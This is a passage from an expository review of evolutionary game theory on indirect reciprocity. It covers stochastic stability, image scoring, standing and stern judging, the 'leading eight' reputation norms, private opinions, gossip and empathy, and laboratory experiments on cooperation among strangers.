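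Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull defended the simpler approach by modelling players who can avoid errors with effort. They found that the usual conclusions about risk dominance still hold in two-player, two-strategy games. The running example suggests why. When everyone gives, a player who lapses saves 1 but forfeits a gift worth 3, a net loss of 2. A mistaken gift when nobody gives loses the player only 1. Players therefore have more reason to guard against lapses, which makes giving even harder to dislodge. In general, a lapse loses b − c and a mistaken gift loses c, so a lapse is the worse error exactly when b > 2c.

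Levine and Pesendorfer respond by explaining where the error rates come from. They distinguish random imitation from innovation and argue that people are far more likely to copy behavior they have seen than to invent a new one. That seems reasonable, but their formal assumption is extreme. The chance that a player innovates must be smaller than the chance that every member of the population changes strategy through random imitation. In a group of ten where random imitation has a probability of one in ten, innovation would need a probability below one in ten billion. The assumption makes the proofs work for very small error rates, but it is hard to believe of real groups.

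### How long the long run is

Even if the prediction is right, a population may take too long to reach the predicted norm. With ten players and a 10% error rate, a group without gifts starts giving after 78 rounds on average. With 100 players, at least 34 must err in the same round, which happens about once in 14 billion rounds. If a round lasts a day, that is about 39 million years. Ending a norm of giving in the larger group would take about 10⁴² rounds.

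In large populations where errors are rare, stochastic stability is therefore of little use for predicting behavior. Current behavior may depend mainly on how the group started. A group of 100 that starts without gifts will remain without them for any period that matters, even though giving is stochastically stable. Stochastic stability is more useful as a measure of resilience, because it identifies the norm that would better withstand a large disturbance.

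Waits can be much shorter when people deal only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993). Suppose 100 people sit in a circle and each exchanges gifts only with the two people next to them. In the running example, a person wants to give if at least a third of their partners follow the norm, so one neighbour out of two is enough. If two people sitting next to each other start giving by mistake, each keeps the other giving, and the person on each side of them starts giving in the next round.

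With a 10% error rate, at least one such pair appears in about 60% of rounds, and giving would reach nearly everyone within a few dozen rounds instead of billions. Refusal does not spread in the same way, because a person stops giving only if both neighbours refuse. But giving spreads this fast only if people meet the same few partners repeatedly. In Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer's model, partners meet at random, so a small cluster of givers is not protected in this way.

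Imitation is not necessarily quicker. In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, two self-recognisers are enough to start the change, but someone must first invent the strategy, and their assumption makes this extremely rare in a large population. If people innovated more often, change would come sooner, but the proof that a strategy needs only to win pairwise contests would no longer apply.

### Who keeps the records

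People can consult an information system only if somebody has gathered the information, and they have little reason to look when bad records are rare. In the flag model with the conduct register, giving to someone with a red flag wastes 1 and forfeits a later gift worth 3, so looking raises the giver's average payoff by 0.04 if 1% of old people have red flags. If looking also reduced the payoff by a fixed amount, however small, that loss would exceed the gain once errors became rare enough.

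Stochastic stability describes what happens when errors become very rare. If people then stop looking at each other's flags, refusers go unpunished and the norm is no longer protected. The flag model therefore works only if information is free or people look for some other reason, such as curiosity about their neighbours.

Curiosity could also explain who supplies the information. Takagi (2011) models overlapping generations in which working adults support their parents and children, and a local community may pass on information about its members' past behaviour. Families can sustain an efficient level of support without an official register if neighbours gossip about each other.

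Takagi uses the model to explain why people in northeast Japan tend to provide better nursing care for their elderly parents and invest more in their children's education than people in the southwest. Takagi attributes this to differences in community networks. The model shows that gossip could have this effect, but it is harder to establish that gossip caused the difference, since the regions may also differ in income, inheritance customs or the availability of public care.

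## Shared reputations: which rules of judgement resist free riders

Neighbours who gossip pass on judgements as well as facts, and they may judge the same refusal mean or principled depending on who asked for help. Such judgements are central to evolutionary biologists' models. In the standard version, one randomly chosen member of a very large population has the chance to give to another. An observer then judges that person good or bad by a rule that all observers share, and everybody accepts the judgement until the person's next turn as giver. Some rules let free riders, who accept gifts and never give, take over the population, while others stop them from becoming established.

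### Image scoring and its critics

Under the simplest rule, a player's reputation depends only on whether they gave or refused. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player a score that starts at 0, rises by one with every gift and falls by one with every refusal. A player with strategy k gives to anyone whose score is at least k. They simulated 100 players, with each gift adding b = 1 to the receiver's payoff and taking c = 0.1 from the giver's. More successful strategies left more offspring, and after 166 generations everyone had k = 0, which meant giving to anyone with at least as many gifts as refusals. Players averaged only 2.5 encounters per generation, so direct reciprocity could not explain the result.

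When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, giving rose and fell in the same cycle as it does between fixed partners. Discriminators, who give only to people with good enough scores, played the role that reciprocators play between fixed partners. When only about ten onlookers saw each act, giving was rarer in larger groups. Strategies with k of 0 or less made up 90% of a population of 20, but only 18% of a population of 100. In a simplified version of the model, giving can resist free riders only if the probability of knowing a recipient's score exceeds c/b. The same limit applies to very patient players when they can see a partner's label only some of the time.

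Nowak and Sigmund conceded that a discriminator who refuses to give to a low scorer lowers their own score. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein in 2001, and Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd in 2003, pressed this objection. Under image scoring, as under other first-order records, people give to low scorers to protect their own scores, so a low score does its holder no harm. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) cites both critiques for the view that such rules cannot maintain giving.

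The economist Robert Sugden had described a remedy in 1986. Under his standing rule, everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing someone in good standing. According to the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, later theorists found that standing usually did better than scoring.

Ulrich Berger defended scoring in 2011 by proposing tolerant scoring, which still considers only a player's own acts but overlooks a single refusal. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) note in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* that giving can evolve under this rule. Tolerance helps because free riders refuse much more often than discriminators. If one person in ten has a bad score, a discriminator refuses twice in a row in only about one in a hundred pairs of encounters, while a free rider always does.

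Under another rule, generous scoring, observers forgive some refusals at random. If errors are negligible, they judge a refuser bad with probability c/b, or one third in the running example (b = 3, c = 1). Players are then indifferent between giving and refusing, as in Takahashi's equilibria. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* shows that every strategy earns the same payoff in a population that follows this rule, so free riders can still spread by chance.

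### Verdicts that depend on reputations

Rules that excuse a justified refusal must depend on reputations. Biologists and economists number the "order" of such rules differently, so this section describes each rule by the information it uses. Image scoring uses only the giver's act. Shunning, simple standing and stern judging also use the recipient's reputation, and *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares these three with image scoring. The last two rules in the table also use the giver's earlier reputation.

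| Giver was | Recipient is | Act | Image scoring | Shunning | Simple standing | Stern judging | Standing | Consistent standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good or bad | good | gives | good | good | good | good | good | good |
| good or bad | good | refuses | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| good | bad | gives | good | bad | good | bad | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuses | bad | bad | good | good | good | good |
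| bad | bad | gives | good | bad | good | bad | good | good |
| bad | bad | refuses | bad | bad | good | good | bad | bad |

The conduct register in the flag model is the same rule as stern judging, and its more lenient variant is simple standing. Under shunning, anyone who meets a bad recipient becomes bad, whether or not they give, so bad reputations spread. Even if observers make mistakes only very rarely, half the population is bad in the long run, and discriminators then withhold half of all gifts.

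### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for successful rules systematically in 2004. An action rule specifies whether to give in each of the four combinations of the giver's and the recipient's reputations, so there are 16 action rules. An assessment rule labels giving and refusing as good or bad in each combination, so there are 256 assessment rules. Of the 4,096 pairs, only eight, which biologists call the leading eight, were evolutionarily stable and kept nearly everyone giving when errors were rare.

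All eight agree on the following verdicts and actions:

- Giving to a good recipient makes the giver good, and refusing a good recipient makes the giver bad, whatever the giver's earlier reputation.
- A good giver refuses a bad recipient and remains good.
- A bad giver can regain a good reputation by giving to a good recipient, and does so.

This leaves three verdicts open: on a good giver who gives to a bad recipient, on a bad giver who gives to a bad recipient, and on a bad giver who refuses a bad recipient. Each can be good or bad, which makes eight assessment rules. The last two verdicts determine what a bad giver should do on meeting a bad recipient. Giving is worthwhile only if it restores the giver's reputation and refusing does not, as under standing and consistent standing. Under the other six rules, the giver refuses.

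Stern judging and standing both belong to the eight, but they can assign different reputations after a refused gift. Suppose Ann is bad because she refused Ben, who was good. She now meets Carl, who is also bad, and refuses him. Under stern judging, this refusal makes her good again, so the next good person she meets should give to her. Under standing, she remains bad, because only a gift can restore her reputation. If she had given to Carl, she would have become good under standing and stayed bad under stern judging. Such cases are unusual when errors are rare. If 2% of the population is bad, only one encounter in 2,500 involves two bad people.

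It is less clear that people accept the justified refusals on which all eight rules depend. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports scenario experiments in which people judged such refusals neither good nor bad, and presents this as a departure from the theory. But if withholding judgement leaves a reputation unchanged, a good giver who refuses a bad recipient stays good, which is all the eight rules require.

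One of the eight, called staying, leaves the giver's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. It is the two-label norm from the economic theory of records, with a way for bad players to regain a good reputation by giving to a good partner. The economists had shown that one such norm works. The biologists found all the norms that work when players have two possible reputations and two possible acts.

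### Why the eight are stable

The value of a good reputation determines whether people will follow a rule. Suppose verdicts do not depend on the giver's earlier reputation, and people give to good recipients and refuse bad ones. If a coin toss decides who can give, a player is a recipient once, on average, before the next turn as giver. A good player then receives b and a bad player nothing, so a good reputation is worth b. A player should give if

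(chance of a good verdict after giving − chance after refusing) × b > c,

and refuse if the left side is less than c. An action rule is evolutionarily stable exactly when it prescribes the better choice in all four combinations of reputations.

When errors are negligible, the difference in chances is 1 for a good recipient, so giving is worthwhile whenever b exceeds c. For a bad recipient, the difference is 0 under simple standing and −1 under stern judging, so refusing is better. Under image scoring, the difference is 1 for both good and bad recipients, so discriminators do better to give to everyone.

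Sixteen further pairs of rules are stable if b exceeds 2c. Under these, a bad player refuses a good recipient and becomes good by doing so. Refusing saves the bad player c, so a good reputation is worth only b − c, which must exceed c. Under some of these rules, bad players refuse everybody. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) compares such a rule to honour cultures, in which people restore their standing by retaliating instead of apologising.

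### Errors, missing information and punishment

Three kinds of error can weaken the incentive to give. Let μ be the probability that an observer assigns the wrong reputation, μₑ the probability that someone who intends to give fails to do so, and ε the probability that observers mistake a refusal for a gift. *Exact conditions* proves that simple standing and stern judging are both stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

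If each error has a probability of 10%, b must be more than 1.54 times c. Wrong verdicts do the most damage because they harm people who gave and help people who refused, and at μ = 50% verdicts are random.

Staying tolerates more errors than the other seven rules. A bad player who meets another bad player remains bad, so a bad reputation lasts longer and players have more reason to avoid one. If one verdict in ten is wrong and there are no other errors, b must exceed 1.25c under stern judging but only about 1.14c under staying.

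Missing information can matter a great deal, but it makes no difference in the first case Kim and Murase consider. Observers miss some acts, and the giver then keeps the old reputation. The condition for stable giving stays the same. If observers see only one act in four, each act is a quarter as likely to affect the giver's reputation, but a reputation lasts four times as long. These effects cancel out, provided that people live long enough for their reputations to affect how others treat them.

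The result changes when the recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown. Kim and Murase return to Nakamura and Masuda's model, in which the giver and the observers know the recipient's reputation with probability q. To keep everyone giving, a norm must treat people of unknown reputation as good, so the condition qb > c applies again.

Punishment can make up for the missing information. Suppose a player can pay α to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by β, and the norm requires this. Bad players now lose b + β whenever others recognise them. Stable giving requires

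q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α,

where the second condition ensures that people are willing to pay for the punishment. In the running example with α = 0.5 and β = 3, people need to know a recipient's reputation in only one sixth of encounters instead of one third. Nearly everyone gives, so people seldom have to punish anyone.

| What goes wrong | Giving is stable if | In the running example | Does punishment help? |
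|---|---|---|---|
| Observers miss some acts | b > c | always | it is unnecessary |
| People know a recipient's reputation only with probability q | qb > c | q is above 1/3 | yes |
| A share μ of verdicts is wrong | (1 − 2μ)b > c | μ is below 1/3 | no |
| A share μₑ of intended gifts fails | (1 − μₑ)b > c | μₑ is below 2/3 | no |
| Observers mistake a share ε of refusals for gifts | (1 − ε)b > c | ε is below 2/3 | yes |

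Punishment is harmful when verdicts are often wrong or intended gifts often fail, because many well-meaning people then have bad reputations. Kim and Murase find that punishment keeps giving stable at higher error rates, but the average payoff is often lower than if nobody gave or punished.

Allowing punishment also makes some strange norms stable. *Exact conditions* describes one in which a player with a bad reputation regains a good one by giving up some of their own payoff to harm a recipient with a good reputation. It interprets this sacrifice as an apology.

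### Practising what one preaches

Simple standing and stern judging are stable under the same conditions, yet stern judging has often done better in evolutionary simulations. *Exact conditions* suggests this is because people who deviate lose more under stern judging. Suppose 2% of the population is bad and 2% of verdicts are wrong. In the running example, an unconditional giver wastes 0.02 per turn as giver under simple standing. Under stern judging, giving to bad recipients also harms the giver's reputation, which raises the total loss to almost 0.08. The larger loss makes it harder for unconditional givers to spread.

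Peña and colleagues call stern judging consistent because people are good exactly when they follow its action rule. Simple standing is not consistent, since good people are supposed to refuse bad recipients but are also judged good if they give. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and consistent standing meet this condition.

To find out how much consistency matters, Peña and colleagues tested 1,048,576 pairs of action and assessment rules in prisoner's dilemmas and in games with other incentives, such as the snowdrift game, where the best response to a refusal is to cooperate. Because both players choose at once, the assessment rules can also take the partner's act into account. The most stable cooperative pairs were all consistent. As errors become rare, consistent standing is the only one of the leading eight that is stable in every game they considered.

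However, all eight are stable throughout the prisoner's dilemma, so a population that plays only gift-giving games can manage with an inconsistent rule. Consistency matters more if people apply one moral rule to many kinds of encounter.

### Competition among moral rules

These stability tests set the resident action rule against only 15 alternatives, introduced one at a time and in tiny numbers. The whole population shares one assessment rule, so newcomers can differ only in how they act. The results therefore leave open how a population comes to adopt an assessment rule and whether several can coexist.

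In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let assessment rules evolve in a model where selection also acts on whole groups, and stern judging emerged. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) replaces inheritance with learning by agents who care about the future. All eight rules can sustain giving if the agents' discount factor exceeds c/b, the same threshold as for two fixed partners. In simulations, agents who at first always refused to give could learn to follow each of the eight action rules. Because the assessment rule was fixed in advance, this model explains how people learn to follow a moral rule better than it explains how they come to share one.

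Adding stereotypes to the standard model makes more action rules stable. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, assume that newcomers sometimes ignore a recipient's own reputation and judge the recipient by the population's general reputation. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and two kinds of error at 2% each, the number of stable pairs with some giving rises from 25 without stereotyping to 60 when newcomers always rely on it. The new stable pairs include a counterpart to each of the leading eight, with the same assessment rule but the opposite action when two bad people meet. In the running example with the same error rates, the counterpart of stern judging becomes stable if newcomers use the stereotype about 3% of the time.

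This supports stereotyping less than it may seem to, because only the newcomers stereotype, and doing so leads them to misjudge some of the people they meet. The counterparts become stable because their rivals have this handicap. The model does not cover the case where everyone stereotypes.

Gaudeul and colleagues drop the shared assessment rule altogether. In their model, players see whether a partner gave last time and whether the recipient of that act had given in the round before. There are four possible records and hence 16 strategies, all of which can compete at once. Only two kinds of stable population give, and both contain a mix of moral rules:

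- If errors are rare and c is less than a fifth of b, some people give to everyone and others refuse only those who refused a giver.
- If c is between a fifth and a half of b, as in the running example, two more types join them. One refuses anyone who refused last time. The other refuses only people who refused a refuser, and so punishes exactly the refusals that most theories call justified.

If c is more than half of b, the only stable outcome is that nobody gives.

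In the first kind of population, occasional misreading of records keeps the two types in balance. A discriminator may refuse someone who gave but whose record was misread as refusing a giver. The discriminator then acquires the record of a free rider, and other discriminators refuse them in turn. The more discriminators there are, the more gifts this mistake loses them, and the better it is to give to everyone. When discriminators are scarce, the mistake matters less and refusing saves c. If b is ten times c and both kinds of error in the model are rare and equally frequent, the two types balance at about 44% discriminators.

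Gaudeul and colleagues also asked 168 people in a laboratory what they would do in response to each record. More than three quarters chose one of the four strategies in the second mix, compared with the quarter expected by chance. But one of the four is unconditional giving, which people may choose out of kindness.

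## Private opinions: what happens when people judge the same person differently

If everyone shares the same opinion of each person, a mistaken opinion deprives someone of a few gifts but has no further effect. But onlookers often form their own opinions, and a single misreading can then lead people with the same moral rule to judge the same act differently. Most models of private opinion keep the standard set-up, except that observers judge the giver separately and each giver acts on their own opinion of the recipient.

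### How one misreading spreads

Suppose fifty people all think well of each other and watch every encounter. Ann gives to Ben, but Carl mistakes the gift for a refusal. Carl now thinks Ann is bad, while the other 48 think she is good. If Carl then gets the chance to help Ann, he refuses and thinks he is justified. Everyone else sees him refuse someone they consider good, so they think badly of him. On average, he will have one turn as a recipient before his next chance to give, so his mistake loses him a gift worth 3.

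More often, someone else meets Ann. Suppose Dora gives to her. Under simple standing a gift to anybody is good, so Carl thinks well of Dora. Ann's next gift also restores his good opinion of her. The mistake does harm only if Carl has to decide whether to give to Ann before then, and the chance of that is one in fifty.

Under stern judging, giving to a bad person is bad, so Carl now misjudges Dora as well as Ann. His opinion of each giver comes to match his opinion of the recipient. As long as the others keep giving, the number of people he misjudges is as likely to rise as to fall.

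In *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid (2021) followed a single disagreement under each of the leading eight, the rules that keep giving stable when reputations are shared. Only four of these rules are certain to restore everyone's good opinion of everyone else. One disagreement leads on average to one further refusal under stern judging, and usually to none under four of the other rules. A population can also split into groups whose members think well of each other and badly of all outsiders.

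### What people think of each other in the long run

In practice, new errors occur before the effects of old ones have faded. Suppose each observer independently gets one verdict in fifty wrong. Under stern judging, two observers who make no error agree about a giver exactly when they already agreed about the recipient. Agreement can therefore carry over to new cases, but errors gradually reduce it. If everyone starts in agreement, two people agree about a third person in 73% of cases after each person has had ten turns as giver on average, and in 51% after fifty turns, which is about as often as they would agree by tossing coins.

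A stern judge approves of a giver exactly when they agree about the recipient. Once people agree only half the time, half of all verdicts are good and people make only half of the possible gifts. A lower error rate delays this result but does not change it. Satoshi Uchida pointed to the problem in 2010, and he and Tatsuya Sasaki calculated the one-half figure in 2013.

Free riders then escape punishment. An observer approves of a free rider's refusal whenever the observer thinks the recipient is bad, which is also half the time. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1), someone who follows the rule earns 1 per round of giving and receiving, and a free rider earns 1.5. Free riders do better whatever the values of b and c.

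Simple standing works much better because a gift earns approval even from observers who disagree about the recipient. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) derived how opinions are distributed when everybody watches every act. By their formulas, people make 96% of the possible gifts when the error rate is 2%. About 96% of people have a good reputation with 98% of observers, but about 2% are outcasts, with a good reputation among only 4% of observers. Most outcasts, like Carl, refused somebody whom nearly everyone else liked. Stern judging produces no such outcasts, since about half the population thinks well of each person.

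### Why it becomes risky to refuse

Even when most people think well of each other, a norm needs its followers to refuse those they think bad. Whether they have reason to do so depends on how far opinions agree. Let x be the chance that an onlooker thinks well of a recipient whom the giver thinks good, and let y be the same chance for a recipient whom the giver thinks bad. If a share μ of verdicts is wrong, people have reason to follow simple standing when

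x(1 − 2μ)b > c > y(1 − 2μ)b.

The left-hand inequality makes it worthwhile to give to people the giver considers good, and the right-hand inequality makes it worthwhile to refuse everyone else. With shared reputations, x is 1 and y is 0, so only the left-hand inequality matters. If opinions are unrelated, x equals y and the two inequalities cannot both hold. First-order records fail for the same reason, because the reward for giving does not depend on whom the giver meets.

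Murase and Hilbe (2024) derive the condition in a general analysis, *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. They prove that when opinions are statistically independent, no norm that supports giving is evolutionarily stable. Ann then can't infer from her own opinion of Ben what Carl thinks of him, so even if she chooses carefully whom to give to, her choices look random to Carl. She does best to give either to everybody or to nobody. At most, following the norm does equally well, as under generous scoring.

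The theorem is compatible with frequent giving. Suppose each act has only one observer, so that opinions are unrelated, and 2% of verdicts are wrong. If everyone follows simple standing, people still make 87.5% of the possible gifts. But they have no reason to refuse anybody. In the running example they earn 1.75 on average, while someone who gives to everyone earns 1.94. Unconditional givers can therefore spread, and if they take over completely, free riders can exploit them. Private opinions thus undermine the stability of a lenient norm much more than the amount of giving while people follow it, whereas under stern judging they undermine both.

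The population does not have to go through the whole cycle. In simulations, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017, *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*) found that discriminators and unconditional givers can coexist stably. Murase and Hilbe note that their theorem does not rule out such mixtures, but nobody has shown that these mixtures can also resist other strategies, such as giving at random.

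### The ranges in which norms hold

When everyone observes the same acts, their opinions are correlated and some norms can be stable. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) examines whether free riders and unconditional givers can invade populations that follow one of the leading eight norms. When errors are rare, simple standing and three similar norms resist both if the benefit to the recipient (b) is between one and two times the cost to the giver (c).

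The upper limit exists because a large benefit makes Ann unwilling to refuse Ben even when she thinks he is bad, although a larger benefit usually makes giving easier to sustain. When she thinks he is bad, he is equally likely to be an outcast or someone she has misread, so y is about one half. In the running example, refusing him saves her 1 but has a 50% chance of losing her a gift worth 3, so she does better to give. If everyone reasons this way, nobody is punished.

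The eight rules differ mainly in how observers judge a gift to a bad recipient:

| Verdict on a gift to a bad recipient | Rules | Gifts made when verdicts are seldom wrong | Resistance to free riders and unconditional givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, if the giver was good | Standing, simple standing, staying and one other | nearly all | if b is between c and 2c |
| Bad if the giver was good, good if the giver was bad | Consistent standing and one other | about 80% | over a wider range |
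| Always bad | Stern judging and "judging" | half or fewer | stern judging never; "judging" only if b is more than about 5 to 10 times c |

"Judging" is the same as stern judging except that a bad giver who refuses a bad recipient stays bad. The table shows that observers who approve of gifts to bad people prevent disagreement from spreading, but they also approve of unconditional givers, which makes them hard to keep out.

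Of the rules that Peña and colleagues tested, the most stable when everyone shared the same opinion of each person were consistent ones, such as stern judging and consistent standing. When opinions are private, stern judging fails but consistent standing stays comparatively robust, so this kind of consistency is not enough to make a rule robust once people disagree.

A companion study, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023), tested 16 rules against each other and found a different range for simple standing. With a 10% error rate, simple standing was stable when b was three times c, but not when b was at most 1.1 times c or at least 20 times c. Image scoring could invade at the low end, and a rule of thinking well of everyone could invade at the high end. Stern judging was never stable.

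The two upper limits differ because the studies use different generous rivals. In the study of the leading eight, the rival gives to everyone. In the companion study, the rival means to think well of everyone but misjudges people as often as others do, and so occasionally refuses. The 2022 formulas imply that, with 10% errors, simple standing resists the first rival until b is about 2.2 times c, and the second until b is about 4.4 times c. With 2% errors, the limits are about 2 and 14. The second limit rises as errors become rarer because the rival then makes fewer unpopular refusals but gains even less from giving to everyone. Whether simple standing survives in the running example depends on whether generous people ever misjudge anyone.

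### Small populations and random copying

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion using simulations of small populations. In the simulations, as Schmid describes them, 50 players imitated more successful players and occasionally tried a new strategy. Each could follow one of the leading eight, give to everyone or give to nobody. A gift cost the giver 1 and was worth 5 to the recipient. Each player saw 90% of encounters, and 5% of observations were wrong.

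Free riders predominated in four of the eight contests. In a fifth, they shared the population with followers of "judging", and nobody gave. The rules "standing" and "staying" became moderately common, but only "consistent standing" took over most of the population. Even under these three rules, players usually gave less than 70% of possible gifts.

At these error rates, consistent standing resisted both free riders and unconditional givers when b was between roughly 1.5 and 5 times c. But throughout that range, it could be invaded by a strategy whose players follow the same rules except that they condemn justified refusals. Players can do better by no longer approving of such refusals when they often look unjustified to somebody.

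Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference between these results and their own to how the strategies were tested. They asked whether a rare rival earns more in a very large population, whereas Hilbe and colleagues asked which strategies take over a small one when luck plays a part. The choice of b = 5 also matters, because it is well above 2c, the limit at which unconditional givers can displace the lenient rules. In the simulations, players also very rarely tried new strategies. When they tried a random strategy one time in a hundred, standing, consistent standing and staying could each coexist with unconditional givers and sustain giving for a considerable share of the time.

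### Gossip, empathy and official verdicts

One way to restore a norm is to bring opinions closer together. In a model of gossip by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe analyse, people first form their own opinions and then repeatedly replace their opinion of someone with another person's. The more they talk, the less often an onlooker thinks badly of someone the giver thinks well of. Their formulas give these results for stern judging in the running example, with 2% of verdicts wrong.

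| Disagreement left after gossip, compared with unrelated opinions | Possible gifts that people make | Is the rule stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | no |
| 82% | 60% | at the threshold |
| 61% | 78% | yes |
| 37% | 94% | yes |
| 0% (a shared verdict) | 98% | yes |

Gossip that removes about a fifth of the disagreement is enough for stability, though people then make only about 60% of the possible gifts. Copying a random opinion helps because people who share a mistake don't then disagree about each other's responses to it, even though copying doesn't in itself make opinions more accurate.

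The model assumes that people pass on what they believe. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which players could lie about their own or others' reputations, and tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. Gossip also takes time, and Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions in larger groups may limit how large a group can get and still keep up giving. They leave open how habits of sharing opinions would evolve if sharing lowered a player's payoff.

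Observers can also reduce disagreement by taking the giver's point of view, without talking about everyone. In 2019, Arunas Radzvilavicius, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied this kind of empathy in moral evaluation. An empathetic observer judges the giver's action by what the giver thought of the recipient. Carl would forgive Dora for helping Ann, because Dora believed Ann was good.

Suppose observers under stern judging take the giver's view half the time, opinions are otherwise unrelated, and 2% of verdicts are wrong. People then make 87.5% of the possible gifts, compared with 50% if observers never take the giver's view. In the running example, they also have reason to follow the rule, both when they should give and when they should refuse.

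Empathy has a weakness: the observer must know what the giver really thought of the recipient. A free rider who refuses everyone can claim to have a low opinion of everyone. Observers therefore need some way to check the giver's sincerity, such as knowing how the giver spoke about the recipient beforehand.

A public institution removes disagreement more completely by issuing one verdict for everybody to adopt. With shared verdicts, stern judging works in the running example at error rates of up to one third. If the institution were wrong 30% of the time, people would still make 70% of the possible gifts. With private opinions, the same rule fails even if each observer is wrong only 2% of the time.

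An institution can also be more accurate than its members. If five observers are each independently wrong 10% of the time and decide by majority, they reach the wrong verdict less than 1% of the time. But somebody has to pay the observers, and players have a reason to bribe anyone who can change a verdict that everybody accepts. The institution also depends on trust. If a fifth of the population ignores its verdicts, both people accept them in only 64% of pairs.

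### Forgiveness, finer scores and second looks

Forgiveness helps two fixed partners recover from mistakes, but it can do harm when opinions are private. Schmid distinguishes two kinds: people can give to someone they think is bad, or they can think well of someone their rule condemns. The second kind made things worse under all of the leading eight, because each observer decides privately whom to forgive. If two observers each independently forgive a refusal one time in four, they disagree about the refuser 37.5% of the time, even though both saw exactly what happened.

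Forgiving in action causes fewer disagreements because everyone can see the gift. It sometimes increased giving slightly, but the leading eight still failed to evolve.

Finer scores are more promising. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), observers add to and subtract from a person's score and give only to people above a threshold. If scores run from 0 to 3 and the threshold is 1, one misread act lowers a top score to 2, which is still above the threshold, so nobody changes their behaviour. Schmid, describing an earlier version of the work, reports that four of the leading eight become more likely to evolve and keep up high rates of giving even with considerable noise. The buffer also protects free riders, who can refuse more often before they lose anything. A rule also fails if it lets people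 with bad scores regain good ones too easily.

Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, put a figure on what milder judgement costs. In their model, both reputations and the size of gifts can take any value between 0 and 1. Let A be the effect of a slightly smaller gift on the giver's reputation, and B the effect of a slightly worse reputation on the gifts a person receives. If the giver's earlier reputation plays no part in the verdict, people have no reason to give slightly less when

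b/c > 1/(AB).

If observers also disregard small differences in the recipient's reputation, disagreements fade when AB is below 1. With A and B both at one half, they fade quickly, but b must exceed 4c. In the running example, AB must be between one third and 1. This condition covers only small departures from the norm, so it does not show that the norm would survive an invasion by outright free riders.

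Observers can also wait until they have seen several acts before judging someone. Under the rule "look twice, forgive once", which Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues proposed in 2024, an observer looks at two acts and thinks badly of a person only if both were bad. Even under stern judging with unrelated opinions, almost everyone has a good reputation when the error rate is 2%, because a misunderstanding has to happen twice before it counts. Free riders still nearly always get a bad reputation, because both of their acts look bad.

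People who refuse only occasionally are harder to deter. In the running example, someone who refuses one recipient in six, chosen at random, looks bad on a given act about 18% of the time and on both acts about 3% of the time. That person earns about 2.07 on average, while someone who follows the rule earns 2. Observers could catch more of these people by looking at a longer series of acts and tolerating a smaller share of refusals, but they would have to wait longer before judging each person.

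## Laboratory tests: how information about the past changes giving

A norm of giving works only if people look at each other's past and act on what they find. Researchers test whether people do this by paying volunteers to play gift-giving games in a laboratory or online. Partners are anonymous, and the experimenter decides what each player sees of a partner's past. If giving differs between sessions that differ only in this information, the information is probably the reason.

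### Strangers without records

Giving is hardest to sustain when players have no record to consult. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, studied groups of four who repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing partners. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Kamei (2020), in *The Perverse Costly Signaling Effect on Cooperation*, reports that these players cooperated 59.5% of the time.

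Kamei ran a similar experiment at the University of York with a continuation probability of 90%. A player who cooperated lost 5 points and the partner gained 20, so this was the mutual version of the gift-giving game with b = 4c. If everyone else followed a contagion strategy, a player who always gave would earn 150 points more than in a game without gifts, while a player who refused from the start would earn only about 37 more. Giving was therefore an equilibrium by a wide margin, but players gave only 42.2% of the time.

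Kamei cites even lower rates from other experiments: 33% in groups of four, 15% in groups of six and 7.5% in groups of fourteen. The folk theorem's critics would expect this, since an equilibrium with giving can exist without players knowing how to reach it.

Most individuals do not seem to follow contagion strategies either. *Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers*, another experiment with anonymous groups of four, found that the plain contagion strategy described the overall behaviour of groups well, but not the behaviour of individuals. Some players persistently refused to give, but this did not stop others from persistently giving, so real groups are less fragile than the contagion model implies. However, the groups did not get better at coordinating on giving with experience.

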